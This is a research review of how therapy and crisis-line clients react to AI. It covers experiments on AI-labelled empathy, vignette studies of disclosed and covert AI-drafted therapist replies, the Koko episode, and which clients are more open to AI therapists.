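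The worry is reasonable, since the audio from an AI notetaker usually goes to a company. But counsellors kept records before AI, often on another company's software, and Emily's counsellor may well have typed notes about her into a database. The notetaker makes a complete record of what she said, where the counsellor might have written a paragraph. It may also involve a company whose plans for the recording she doesn't know. Research can also pass people's words to outside companies. Bates and colleagues, for example, gave their participants' anonymised answers to ChatGPT to check their own reading of them.

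Some people would drop this objection if the software improved. Alex did not trust AI with sensitive data "in its current state" but could imagine that changing. Others, such as Ethan, may be harder to persuade. He trusted AI "about as much as I trust the government", and better encryption would be unlikely to change that.

### The same kind of message with a different label

Interviews can't show whether people object to what a chatbot says or to the fact that it's a chatbot, because a real chatbot differs from a therapist in both ways. Researchers can separate the two by changing who people think wrote a message.

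An early experiment of this kind was *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), by Yin, Jia and Wakslak. Participants described a complex situation they were dealing with and received a reply written by either a person or AI. The researchers varied the label separately, so some people read AI's words believing a human had written them, and others the reverse. AI's replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI, whoever had written it.

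These effects roughly cancelled out. When the labels were accurate, people felt equally heard by AI and by humans, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025). The AI in that experiment is now several generations old, so the experiment's design matters more today than the AI's wording.

Rubin and colleagues (2025) simplified the design by having AI write every reply. Zhao (2025) repeated one of their studies in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*. The researchers told each participant, at random, that their partner was either an AI or another participant. The participant described a recent emotional experience, then waited 60 seconds while the partner supposedly wrote an answer. In fact, a language model wrote every answer, following instructions to respond to the particular experience and to express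 three aspects of empathy: understanding the person's feelings, sharing them, and wanting to help. The participant then rated how empathic the answer was.

Each participant got an answer tailored to what they had written. But the same model wrote the answers for both groups under the same instructions, and participants were randomly assigned to the groups, so any reliable difference in the ratings must come from what people believed.

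Among 725 participants, those who believed a person had answered rated the reply 0.34 standard deviations more empathic than those who believed an AI had. If one participant were picked at random from each group, the one who believed a person had answered would give the higher rating about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the belief made no difference. The effect was slightly larger, 0.43, on a measure of mutual warmth, energy and trust. Zhao found effects of 0.47 on empathy and 0.37 on the other measure, with 272 participants and a different language model. Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that Rubin and colleagues found the same preference across nine studies with more than 6,000 people.

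So the source matters, but the average empathy rating in Zhao's study was still above 8 out of 10 in both groups.

Zhao also asked about the three aspects of empathy separately. People who thought AI had answered rated the response clearly lower on sharing their feelings and on wanting to help. For understanding, the gap was smaller and not statistically significant. Rubin and colleagues did not find this pattern in the study Zhao repeated, but did in a later one. The pattern resembles what Jake wrote. People seem fairly willing to believe that AI has understood them, but less willing to believe that it feels anything or wants to help.

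### Choosing a human, then preferring AI's reply

In these experiments the researchers decided who would answer, whereas clients usually have some choice. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let people choose and always told them the truth about the source. In their most realistic study, 148 people each described six situations from their own lives in which they would have liked empathy, and chose whether a human or AI should reply to each one. The researchers then obtained real replies from the chosen source for up to two of each person's situations.

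People chose a human 58% of the time, with a range of 57% to 62% across all four studies. The preference was consistent but not strong, and in two of the studies about a quarter of participants chose AI most of the time. Yet when people read the replies, they rated the AI replies as more empathic and felt more heard by them. In the study of real situations, the gap was about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

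The size of that gap depended on who wrote the human replies. When undergraduate research assistants wrote them, AI's lead was 0.8 to 0.9 points. It fell to about 0.2 when the researchers used replies that earlier work had selected for quality, some of them written by trained crisis responders. Good therapists might close the gap. One weakness of the ratings is that people rated AI's replies only when they had asked for AI, and they may have chosen it for problems where they expected it to do well.

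Still, the results suggest that bad writing is not the only reason people avoid AI. *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026), a review by Ong, Goldenberg, Inzlicht and Perry, reaches a similar conclusion from a wider set of studies. It notes that people prefer human empathy even when they have to wait for it.

### Why it might matter that someone chose to listen

One explanation, set out in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* (2026), is that people value a reply more when someone has given up something to make it. When a friend visibly chooses to spend time and emotional energy on a difficult conversation, the other person has evidence that they matter to the friend. The choice also strengthens the relationship, so that each can turn to the other in future. A chatbot gives up nothing by replying and would reply to anyone, so the same sentence from a chatbot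 isn't evidence that the person matters to it.

*What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) presents a related argument that patients in medical care have to sense that the carer attends to their experience, respects it, and wants to help because their well-being matters for its own sake. Some writers go further and say that the carer must really feel something in response to the patient's joy or suffering, not just name the emotion correctly.

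Clients pay therapists to listen, but the fee covers only the hour, and a therapist could spend much of it half listening. If a therapist remembers in March something a client mentioned in passing in January, the client can reasonably take that as a sign of interest that the fee did not buy.

Some crisis-line workers believe that clients would feel the difference between a chatbot and a person. *Crisis-line workers’ perspectives on AI in suicide prevention* (2025) quotes a volunteer who feared that people texting a chatbot might conclude there was "no person in the world who actually cares about them". This is a worker's guess about how texters would react. If it is right, the effect would matter most for people who already think that nobody cares.

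Wenger and colleagues' results only partly support the argument. The more effort people saw in a reply, the more empathic they found it and the more heard they felt. In two of the studies, this link was stronger for human replies than for AI replies. But people also thought the AI replies had taken more effort than the human ones, the opposite of what the argument predicts. They may have answered as though AI were a person, judging how much work such a reply would have taken a human without considering whether anyone had made that effort.

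### Why the words might help anyway

The opposing view is that a message does a client some good if it leaves her calmer and less alone, and it is not obvious why the writer's feelings should change that. AI is also available at any hour and doesn't get tired. The Association for Psychological Science's article quotes the psychologist Mark Thornton, who argues that AI's empathy is a synthesis of human empathy, because the models learned it from what countless people wrote to comfort one another.

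Some people feel cared for by an AI even when they know it isn't a person. A 47-year-old man in *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* (2025) said of ChatGPT, "I felt cared for and listened to", and made clear that he knew he wasn't talking to a human. People who already use ChatGPT for support are likely to be those who find it helpful. Experiments avoid this selection bias, and some have also found benefits. *Third-party evaluators* describes earlier research in which people disclosed their feelings in a 25-minute conversation and benefited emotionally, psychologically and in their sense of the relationship, whether they believed the listener was a human or an AI.

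In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) ran six experiments with 3,341 employed American adults on support after minor unpleasant events such as rude remarks. In the first three, people reported better well-being after support from AI than from a human, because they were less afraid of being judged.

Rubin and colleagues asked how empathic a reply was, while Raveendhran and Foulk asked how people felt afterwards, so their results don't necessarily conflict. A person can feel better after a message and still think it came from something that doesn't care. Whether feeling better or being cared for matters more probably depends on the occasion. At two in the morning, with her heart racing, Ruth may only want steady instructions for getting through the next ten minutes. If she finally tells someone about her drinking, she may want to know that a person who has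 heard the truth still thinks well of her. A chatbot could write that it still thinks well of her, but she would have little reason to believe it.

### From one reply to months of therapy

Almost all of this evidence comes from brief exchanges with strangers. In Rubin and colleagues' experiment, the imagined human was an anonymous participant who had spent a minute on a reply. That is very different from a therapist who has known a client for a year. Wenger and colleagues acknowledge that AI may make people feel more heard than a human stranger does, but less heard than a human they have a relationship with. Raveendhran and Foulk say they cannot tell whether their results extend to serious emotional difficulties, sustained support or meetings in person.

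The effect of the label could therefore be larger in therapy, where the client has more human attention to lose. The effect could also shrink as people get used to AI. Wenger and colleagues cite some evidence that good experiences with AI reduce people's aversion to it, and suggest that repeated use of a chatbot for support might do the same.

The experiments are also most relevant to chatbots and AI-assisted replies. They are much less relevant to an AI notetaker, because it doesn't send Ruth any messages.

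A high rating given straight after a message also doesn't reliably show that therapy is working. A client may rate a sympathetic message above a challenging one that would have helped her more, as Cadena and colleagues' objection to flattering chatbots implies.

AI's advantage in wording may also wear off. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* compared 3,265 supportive replies from six language models with 1,290 written by people. A single sequence of moves, drawn from a list that includes validating the person's feelings and paraphrasing what they said, fitted 83% to 90% of the models' replies, and 60% to 83% in a separate set. The human replies were more varied. A client who writes to a chatbot every week would probably notice the pattern, which isn't visible to someone who reads a single reply in an experiment, and she might eventually find the same warm opening hard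 to take seriously.

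## How do clients react when AI helps write a therapist's replies?

When people imagine a therapist using AI to write or suggest replies, they dislike it even if the therapist tells the client, and dislike it much more if the therapist hides it. Evidence from real conversations is more limited. On one large crisis line, a small but growing share of clients suspected they were talking to AI, although human counsellors were answering them. In a few accounts, clients discovered that their therapist was secretly using AI, and at least one of them left.

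### Disclosed and covert AI in imagined therapy

Shaw and Bell tested both kinds of use in a vignette study, *Acceptability of AI-assisted psychotherapy to prospective patients and their intent to continue treatment* (August 2026). According to Psychiatric News' *For Psychotherapy Patients, No AI Is Better Than Any AI*, they asked 201 adults (average age 43) about five versions of therapy. One version involved no AI. In the other four, AI helped with the therapist's replies, either in live telehealth sessions or in text messages, and its use was either disclosed or hidden.

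Therapy without AI scored 6.57 for acceptability on a scale from 1 to 7. Psychiatric News reports the other results as drops from that figure, so subtracting each drop from 6.57 gives the score.

| Version of therapy | Drop from therapy without AI | Implied score (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 6.57 |
| Text, AI disclosed | 2.89 | 3.68 |
| Telehealth, AI disclosed | 3.09 | 3.48 |
| Telehealth, AI covert | 4.65 | 1.92 |
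| Text, AI covert | 4.80 | 1.77 |

The penalty for using AI at all is therefore about three points. Concealing it adds another 1.91 points in text therapy and 1.56 in telehealth, measured as the gap between disclosed and covert use in the same kind of therapy. AI use itself accounts for 60% of the total drop in text therapy and 66% in telehealth, so a therapist who discloses it avoids only the remaining 40% or 34%.

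That split probably understates how much people mind concealment, because the lowest possible score was 1. Disclosed AI lowered the text score to 3.68, so concealment could lower it by at most another 2.68 points. The actual drop was 71% of that maximum for text and 63% of the corresponding maximum for telehealth.

The average for covert use in text therapy is so low that at least 74% of participants must have scored it below 4, the midpoint of the scale. The averages for disclosed use show much less about how participants' views were distributed. An average of 3.68 could mean that nearly everyone was lukewarm, or that half the participants were fairly content and the other half strongly opposed it. The difference matters to a clinic deciding whether to offer AI-assisted messages as an option.

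Shaw and Bell also compared both kinds of therapy with a single version without AI. If people like therapy by text less than therapy in person, some of the 2.89-point drop may reflect that rather than AI. The effect is unlikely to be large, since the drop for telehealth was slightly bigger. This problem doesn't affect the penalty for concealment, which was measured by comparing text with text and telehealth with telehealth.

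Asking people about covert use is odd because anyone who reads the scenario knows what the client in it doesn't. If Ruth's therapist secretly had AI draft the reply to her message about Thursday's session, Ruth would think no worse of the therapy until she found out. Scores below 2 reflect how people judge the therapist's conduct, and perhaps how they expect people would feel on discovering it. They can't show how therapy goes for clients who never find out.

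Willingness to continue therapy followed a similar pattern and was lowest for covert use. The answers were again hypothetical, so respondents didn't face the consequences of leaving a real therapist, which may include joining another waiting list and retelling their story to a stranger.

The participants came from the general public, and people actively seeking therapy might answer differently. But the dislike of AI was consistent across demographic groups and levels of experience with therapy, so the result is less likely to depend on people who have never met a therapist. Participants who were familiar with therapeutic chatbots were slightly more positive about disclosed use. Shaw and Bell asked only about AI that helps with communication, so their scores don't measure attitudes to AI notetakers.

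A loss of about three points out of a possible six seems much larger than the modest effect of an AI label in experiments on single messages. Dolan (2026), in *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy*, reports a similar effect of the label on readers of therapy transcripts. But participants in these studies were judging different things. People who rate a message can read it, and good wording can make up for an author they don't want. Shaw and Bell's participants were judging whether a therapist should work this way at all. Someone could think an AI-drafted message is kind and still object to paying a therapist who sends it.

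Shaw and Bell conclude that "transparency may be necessary but insufficient" to preserve people's sense that therapy has integrity. Their results support this for disclosure alone, but don't show whether a fuller explanation of what the AI does and what happens to the client's data would raise the score.

### Suspicion on a crisis line staffed by humans

Clients can also react as if AI were involved when it is not. *Are you an AI?* (Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 75,777 WhatsApp conversations held between 31 May 2024 and 31 March 2025 on the Vandrevala Foundation's helpline in India. Trained human counsellors conducted all the conversations, which contained more than 2.2 million messages. The foundation forbids counsellors from using unsanctioned AI in live chats, though the researchers acknowledge that a few may have done so secretly.

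A large language model searched the conversations and found 1,157, or 1.5%, in which the client suspected AI. The share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. Shah and colleagues link suspicion to the public's growing familiarity with AI, which is plausible, but they did not test whether the service or its clients had changed over the same period. Clients who suspected AI were more likely than clients overall to be male (39% against 29%) and to be aged 18 to 24 (61% against 53%).

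The real level of suspicion was probably higher than 1.5%. The model was instructed to look for explicit questions such as "Are you a bot?" and to leave out ambiguous ones such as "Are you real?" unless the context made the meaning clear. It also could not detect clients who wondered but never asked.

Clients who asked about AI were not necessarily objecting to it. In 895 of the 1,157 conversations, the client's attitude to AI was unclear. The client clearly wanted a human in 250, was ambivalent in ten and wanted AI in two. One client told the counsellor that "it's still fun talking to bots tbh".

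The most common objection was the one students and patients raise in interviews, that AI lacks empathy. The model identified 226 clients who suggested this, 156 who thought AI untrustworthy and 150 who thought it unhelpful, but only 32 who were worried about privacy. One client had come to the helpline for something other than "comforting words" and asked to end the session, explaining that ChatGPT and Meta's AI could already provide those.

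Suspicion can also change how a client behaves before anyone discusses it. Another client apologised for having been rude after learning that the supposed bot was a human counsellor. A client who suspects a bot might also give short answers or leave out the most painful part, and the counsellor would not know why.

### What made clients suspicious

Most suspicion (69%) arose in the first half of the conversation. In 601 of the 1,157 conversations, the model identified no clear trigger in the counsellor's behaviour. In the rest, the most common trigger was a counsellor not answering the client's questions (231 conversations), followed by repetitive or formulaic replies (188), impersonal replies (161) and long delays (110). A conversation could have more than one trigger.

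The clients' messages illustrate these categories. One client wrote, "You are a bot right?" and then, "I feel ignored". Another complained that the counsellor kept repeating the same question without offering a solution. A third asked why the counsellor was so formal and requested "some chill motivation" after a year of talking to AI chat apps.

Shah and colleagues suggest that a human counsellor might write like this when handling several chats at once or working through a standard set of safety and intake questions. If someone writes that he can't go on and receives a scripted question about his safety, he may well think a program sent it, even though the counsellor has a good reason to ask.

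Some of the early suspicion may have been about the helpline's automated messages rather than the counsellors. Many conversations open with these messages, which give disclaimers or ask what the client needs help with. The helpline marks them as automated, but clients could still mistake them for the counsellor's own. Shah and colleagues did not separate suspicion of these messages from suspicion of the counsellor, which could help explain why 61% of the suspicion in the first quarter of conversations had no clear trigger.

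The list of triggers is the weakest part of the study. The model looked for triggers only in the conversations where a client had suspected AI, so we don't know how often counsellors were slow or repetitive in the other 74,620. If they were slow just as often there, delay would not explain why some clients suspected AI. People also found the triggers hard to identify. When two research assistants labelled the same conversations, their agreement was only 0.37 on the F1 score, which measures overlap and is 1 when the labels are identical. The model's agreement with human labels was 0.44.

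Nearly all of these clients were presumably wrong about their counsellor, and people do little better when AI really has written some of the replies. Healio's *ChatGPT shows promise in generating therapeutic responses* (2025) describes a study in which adults read therapists' and ChatGPT's responses to couples therapy scenarios. They identified the source only slightly more often than chance. A client who has read her therapist's messages for a year might notice a change of style that a stranger would miss. Even so, clients may suspect a therapist who writes stiffly but has never used AI, and may not suspect one who carefully edits AI's drafts.

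### Does reassurance help?

In 975 of the 1,157 conversations, the counsellor responded to the suspicion with reassurance, such as "I assure you; this is not ai!" Afterwards, 534 of these clients were less suspicious and 269 moved on to other matters (82.4% in total). In the other 182 conversations, the counsellor didn't address the suspicion and redirected the client to the problem they had come about. Of these clients, 87 (47.8%) moved on.

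Clients ended the conversation far more often after redirection (57 of 182, or 31%) than after reassurance (33 of 975, or 3%). On a crisis line, some of those who left may have been in danger.

Shah and colleagues write that counsellors who acknowledged a client's doubt that they were human and offered reassurance had markedly better results than those who avoided the subject. This is unsurprising, and human counsellors lose nothing by confirming that they are human. But counsellors were not randomly assigned to reassure or redirect, and the two sets of conversations already differed. The model had labelled the counsellor as failing to answer the client's questions in 133 of the 182 conversations with redirection (73%), compared with 76 of the 975 with reassurance (8%).

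We can't attribute the whole difference between those figures to reassurance. The clients whom counsellors redirected may already have felt ignored, in which case many might have left regardless of what the counsellor said about AI. The two labels may also describe the same event, because a counsellor who sidesteps "Are you a bot?" has failed to answer a question.

A lack of reassurance may also be the result of a client leaving rather than the cause. A client who asks whether she is talking to a bot and closes the chat ten seconds later gives the counsellor little chance to reassure her. A counsellor who thinks a client is at immediate risk may reasonably return to the danger before answering her question, and such a conversation may be more likely to end badly for reasons unrelated to AI.

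The model's labels add further uncertainty. To check them, Shah and colleagues had five research assistants label a sample of 100 conversations. The model and the humans agreed closely on what the counsellor did, with a kappa of 0.89. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) They agreed much less on how the client reacted, with a kappa of 0.53. Two humans agreed with each other even less, at 0.47, so the difficulty is partly in the task, because it is hard to tell from a few typed words whether someone feels reassured or has given up asking.

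The categories overlap, because under the labelling guide a client who "drops the topic" counts as less suspicious, while one who drops it neutrally counts as having moved on. None of the 182 clients in the redirection group counted as less suspicious, perhaps because the counsellor had given them no reassurance to accept. The combined figures of 82.4% and 47.8% are therefore a fairer comparison than the share who became less suspicious.

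Random labelling mistakes would usually make two groups look more alike, so they are unlikely to have produced a gap as wide as 3% against 31%. A consistent bias is more worrying, because the same model read each whole conversation and assigned all the labels together. A conversation that ended badly may therefore have led it to judge the counsellor's reply as more evasive. The published agreement figures cover only the labels, not the earlier selection of 1,157 conversations from 75,777. The paper gives the model as GPT-4.1 in the main text but GPT-4o in the supplement.

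Even if reassurance worked here, it came from counsellors who could truthfully say that they were human and were writing their own messages. A therapist who uses AI to draft replies can truthfully say only that she is human. If she explains how she uses AI, she is asking the client to accept the arrangement that Shaw and Bell's participants scored at about 3.5 out of 7.

### Clients who found out

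Mudita Rastogi, a family therapist, describes one client's reaction in *AI in the Therapy Room*, an article for the American Association for Marriage and Family Therapy. The client, whom Rastogi calls Dina, discovered that her new therapist was secretly using AI to help conduct their sessions. Dina confronted the therapist, who apologised, admitted to poor judgement and explained that the prompts were meant to make the responses as helpful as possible. The therapist also said that nobody had recorded their conversations and that the prompts had contained no protected health information.

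This reassurance addressed one of Dina's fears, that her health information and feelings were "out on the internet", but she still ended therapy. She felt misled and wondered why her therapist was not competent enough to manage without AI. Nobody in the interview studies complained that using AI meant a therapist was making less effort, but Dina took it as a sign that hers was less skilled. This may be a particular risk when a client has had only a few sessions to form an opinion.

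Dina minded both the AI and the secrecy, which fits Shaw and Bell's results well. But this is a single case, told second-hand, and it reached Rastogi because Dina was upset enough to ask a stranger for advice. A client who found out and didn't mind would have had no reason to get in touch.

Al-Sibai's *Patients Furious at Therapists Secretly Using AI* reports similar cases from MIT Technology Review, which found therapists using ChatGPT and other models for emails and replies to messages, among other things. One client said, "He was taking what I was saying and putting it into ChatGPT." That made privacy a concern, as well as who wrote the replies. Al-Sibai describes serious damage to clients' trust. But journalists, too, hear mainly from people with a grievance, so these stories can't show how often therapists use AI this way or how many clients would mind.

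### The Koko experiment

The best-known case comes from Koko, a free online service where people post about their troubles and other users, not therapists, reply with support. In October 2022 Koko let those users draft replies with GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, and then edit, send or reject the drafts. Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* reports that this involved about 4,000 people and 30,000 messages.

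Rob Morris, Koko's co-founder, described the test on Twitter in January 2023. He wrote that users had rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than messages people wrote alone, and that response times had fallen by half, to well under a minute. But he added that "once people learned" a machine had helped write the messages, "it didn't work".

Most readers took this to mean that Koko had deceived its users, who rejected the messages once they learned the truth. *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* gives this account, and Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Could Help Provide Therapy, but Caution Is Needed* also reports that users disliked the replies once they knew about the AI. But Morris told Gizmodo that the "people" in his tweet were himself and his team, that Koko had explained the AI when users signed up, and that each AI-assisted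 message had carried the note "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". New Scientist's *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023) carries a correction reflecting his account.

If Morris is right, Koko's users knew that AI had helped write the messages they liked, and there is no evidence that they rebelled. This seems to conflict with Shaw and Bell's results, but the two can be reconciled. Koko's users were rating messages they had just received from strangers on a free service, and they may have been grateful for a quick answer. They also had no therapist whose attention they might lose. The Koko result is weak evidence in any case, because Morris announced it in tweets and the people who wrote the replies chose when to use the bot.

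A note on a message does not prove that the reader understood it. The ethicist Art Caplan said it was "somewhat murky" whether users knew about Koko's experiment or had consented to it, and called it highly unethical if they had not. Researchers and journalists also criticised Koko for running the test without review by an ethics board.

The criticism came from Twitter rather than from Koko's users. Koko had already ended the test after a few days because the messages "felt kind of sterile", Morris told Gizmodo. He thought they were well written but formulaic, and said he could recognise the bot's style. His reaction resembles the crisis-line clients' complaints about repetitive replies, except that he knew AI was involved and had read far more of its messages than any one user would.

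### A ban that clients can't check

Some services now prohibit this kind of help. The online therapy company BetterHelp says in *Where clinical excellence meets responsible AI* that therapists must write all clinical responses themselves and may not use outside AI tools such as ChatGPT to communicate with clients. BetterHelp uses its own AI for other purposes, such as matching clients with therapists and reducing paperwork, and promises to disclose that use.

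BetterHelp's policy fits what people seem to want. Shaw and Bell's participants disliked AI in the conversation itself, and a ban avoids negative reactions both to AI and to hiding its use. But BetterHelp has a commercial interest in telling clients that a human writes every word, and we can't tell from a written rule how often therapists break it. The Vandrevala Foundation had a similar rule, and Shah and colleagues still could not rule out secret use. Clients can't check for themselves either, because they are poor at recognising AI's writing. Rastogi advised Dina to ask her next therapist to describe every way they or their organisation use AI to plan, conduct and manage therapy.

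## Which clients are more open to AI, and why?

People who find it hard to trust others or open up to them seem somewhat more willing to accept an AI therapist. But most of the evidence comes from questionnaires about hypothetical services, and people's general opinion of AI predicts their answers much better than their personality does. People also do not reliably tell a computer more than they would tell a human.

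### When the human feels intrusive

Psychologists often describe these differences in terms of attachment, meaning what a person has learned to expect from anyone they depend on. Securely attached people assume others will usually be there for them. People high in attachment anxiety fear rejection and want a lot of reassurance. People high in attachment avoidance keep their distance, either because they insist they don't need anyone (dismissing) or because they want closeness but expect it to hurt (fearful).

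A chatbot could suit people with either anxious or avoidant attachment. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, point out that an anxious person can ask it for comfort repeatedly without worrying about being a burden, while an avoidant person stays in control and has no obligations to it.

Clients' openness to AI may also depend on epistemic trust, the readiness to treat what another person communicates as reliable and relevant to oneself. If Ruth's therapist says the panic will pass, and Ruth assumes therapists say this to everyone, the remark won't help her much. She might listen more readily to a program that has no motives, or she might distrust both. *The paradox of agency in psychotherapy*, a study of mainly young, well-educated Chinese participants, calls a therapist's agency a "double-edged sword" and lists a chatbot's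 lack of intentions as one of its advantages.

Self-stigma and fear of intimacy lead to a similar prediction. If Ruth is ashamed of her drinking, she may dread her therapist's reaction more than being recorded. Symptoms can have the same effect, most obviously in social anxiety, where people fear others' judgement.

In *Trust, Anxious Attachment, and Conversational AI Adoption Intentions in Digital Counseling*, Wu, Liew and Dorahy (2025) surveyed 239 American adults who had never used AI counselling. People with more attachment anxiety were slightly more willing to try it, but only after the researchers adjusted for age and gender; the simple correlation was a negligible 0.06. Attachment avoidance had no significant effect. The researchers had expected insecurely attached people to be less willing, because they tend to be less trusting.

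All of this concerns AI as the therapist. With an AI notetaker, the client still talks to a human therapist, and what they say is also recorded, so clients who fear judgement might like it least. The studies below didn't measure this.

### The survey of psychology students

In *Predicting Engagement With Conversational Agents in Mental Health Therapy*, Guglielmucci and Di Basilio (2025) invited 876 psychology students at an Italian university to complete a questionnaire, and 736 did. The students rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to have psychotherapy "solely facilitated" by AI, with no human psychologist. They also completed scales for epistemic trust, attachment, personality and fear of intimacy with helping professionals.

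Epistemic trust was the most consistent psychological predictor of willingness. However, Guglielmucci and Di Basilio reworded the trust scale to be about AI, with statements such as "When I have a personal problem, I usually ask AI for advice". Someone who agrees with that will naturally be more willing to have AI therapy, so we can't tell from this result whether people who trust, or distrust, other people are more open to AI.

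Students who were more afraid of sharing personal things with a professional were also more willing, as the theory predicts, but the effect was small. The paper gives an odds ratio of 1.09, so each extra point on the fear scale raised the odds of a more willing answer by 9%. That figure comes from a model that Guglielmucci and Di Basilio rejected because the data violated its assumptions. In their preferred model, the ratio was between 1.01 and 1.03, and the ratio for trust was 1.24 instead of 1.75.

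The paper's text and tables conflict on other points. The abstract says that avoidantly attached people were more inclined towards AI, but the tables show them slightly less inclined. The discussion links detachment, a tendency to withdraw from other people, to greater willingness, but in both models detachment is associated with less willingness. Guglielmucci and Di Basilio also write that avoidant students were less inclined to see a human therapist, although the survey's only question about willingness was about AI. The finding on fear of sharing is the most useful one here, but it is weak.

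### Three groups among 1,612 people

*The Most Vulnerable Are Prone to Use AI Therapists*, a larger study by Békés and colleagues, sorted 1,612 clinicians, patients and potential patients by psychological profile. It used cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups people whose answers resemble one another, and found three groups.

| Group | Acceptance of AI chatbots and avatars | Acceptance of video therapy with a human |
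|---|---|---|
| Avoidant, not trusting | Higher than the secure group | Lower than the secure group |
| Young, anxious, ambivalent, with more symptoms | Higher than the secure group | Lower than the secure group |
| Secure, trusting, healthy | Lowest | Highest |

An earlier version of the study called the second group "gullible" instead of "ambivalent". The change affects how to interpret the group, since a clinic should worry more about people who accept AI because they believe whatever they hear than about people with mixed feelings.

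The abstract reports significant differences in AI acceptance but not their size. With 1,612 people, even a difference too small to matter in practice can be statistically significant. "Higher acceptance" also doesn't necessarily mean enthusiasm for AI or a preference for it over a human.

This study very probably shares its sample with the survey by Békés and Aafjes‐van Doorn, which had 1,629 participants. Both studies have the same lead author, recruited clinicians, patients and potential patients through Prolific, and covered the same three services. Neither the survey paper nor the cluster study's abstract mentions an overlap, but it would be a mistake to count them as independent evidence.

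The overlap matters most for the finding that people with experience of therapy accept AI less. Both studies report it, but it is probably one finding reported twice. It is also weaker than it first appears. In the survey, patients scored chatbots 2.89 out of 5 and the public scored them 2.98. The difference is described as significant in the text but is not significant in the results table (p = 0.224). The public sample was also about eight years older on average, and older participants were more accepting. After the researchers adjusted for age, the groups no longer differed significantly in their acceptance of AI, though some differences returned when they compared people of similar ages.

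In the same survey, chatbots averaged 2.92 across all participants, while video therapy with a human averaged 3.81. A group with a vulnerable psychological profile would have to differ greatly from the other participants to prefer the chatbot.

General attitudes to AI predicted acceptance of chatbots better than anything else measured. Positive attitudes correlated with acceptance at 0.44, compared with 0.13 for age. In Wu and colleagues' study, trust in AI counselling correlated at 0.77 with willingness to try it. These figures are partly inflated, because agreeing that AI is "competent and effective in providing mental support" is already close to saying you would use it. Even so, a therapist would probably learn more about how clients will react by asking what they think of AI than by assessing their attachment style.

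### What patients with social anxiety valued

Hlynsson, Vernmark and colleagues (2026), in *Patient experience and psychologists' attitudes toward AI in psychological treatment*, analysed telephone interviews with 11 patients who had used an AI assistant in a Swedish trial of treatment for social anxiety disorder, an intense fear of being judged by others. The assistant replaced the human therapist who would otherwise have supported each patient. Patients could send it up to 75 messages a day.

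Patients valued being able to reach the AI in the evening, when a difficult moment was still fresh, instead of "storing up" problems for a weekly appointment. One praised its "unfathomable patience" in explaining the same thing repeatedly. They also valued the privacy and said the AI let them avoid the stigma of seeking help. This could be especially important in social anxiety, because most people with the disorder never seek treatment, and those who do typically wait about 16 years.

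But using AI could carry its own stigma. One patient said, "I haven't told my friends that I've been working with an AI therapist", expecting them to question it. The patient had also discussed this stigma with the AI. Despite the AI's privacy and patience, patients did not see it as equal to a person. They kept comparing it with a human therapist, and one found it "cast in a mold".

These 11 people had agreed to AI treatment and then volunteered to talk about it, so they were probably more favourable to AI than most clients. The study also left out three patients who would only do the interview in writing. They may have been among those who found talking to a stranger hardest, and so had the most to gain from AI.

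### A listener who can't judge you

Hlynsson and colleagues worry that the feature these patients liked could keep them anxious. Contact that never involves another person may become a "safety behavior", something a person does to feel protected from what they fear. For example, someone afraid of sounding stupid might rehearse every sentence before speaking in a meeting. When the meeting goes well, she credits the rehearsal and never learns that she could have managed without it, so she stays afraid.

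Telling only a chatbot could work in the same way. The patient gets understanding without risking anyone's bad opinion, and she may feel better every evening but still eat lunch alone at work. With a human therapist, she can also practise opening up to another person.

Hlynsson and colleagues raised this as a theoretical risk but did not test it. Some of what their patients said suggests the opposite. They described agreeing with the AI on something to try, facing the situation and then going back to discuss it. Their average score on a social anxiety questionnaire fell from 66 to 52 during treatment, although a study of 11 volunteers can't show how much of that was due to the AI. An AI that keeps encouraging patients to face other people seems much less likely to become a way of avoiding them than one that only sympathises.

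*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* gives some reason for concern. Researchers surveyed students three times and found that those who felt more supported by chatbots later reported more anxiety about social interaction, which predicted loneliness. But feeling supported by chatbots at the second survey also predicted less loneliness at the third. Students may have turned to chatbots because they were already becoming more anxious.

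Therapists have a related worry about dependence. Hlynsson and colleagues also asked psychologists to imagine an avatar of themselves that clients could talk to between sessions. One replied that clients are meant to go without the psychologist's support some of the time, because that is how they build independence. The patients had praised constant availability, though in a different tool.

### Do people tell a computer more?

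If people fear a machine's judgement less, they should be more open with it. The best-known evidence is a 2014 experiment by Lucas and colleagues. *Measuring the "Interaction Gap" in Drama Therapy with AI* (Kang, 2026) reports that participants in the experiment spoke more openly about sensitive matters with a virtual interviewer than with a human. Researchers have connected this with feeling anonymous. *The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being* cites another study in which employees preferred AI counsellors to human ones for talking about stress or anxiety, though employees may have particular reasons to keep such things from a person at work.

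Other experiments have found no difference. Kang cites a 2018 study by Ho, Hancock and Miner in which people disclosed about as deeply to a chatbot as to a human. The study had only 98 participants, according to *Replika in the Metaverse*, so it could have missed a modest difference.

A newer experiment even found that people were less willing to confide in a chatbot than in a doctor. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation with a doctor in person, a doctor typing on a screen or a chatbot. Each consultation used the same wording and ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 with the doctor in person, 4.23 with the doctor on screen and 3.85 with the chatbot.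 People felt no less inhibited with the chatbot than with either doctor.

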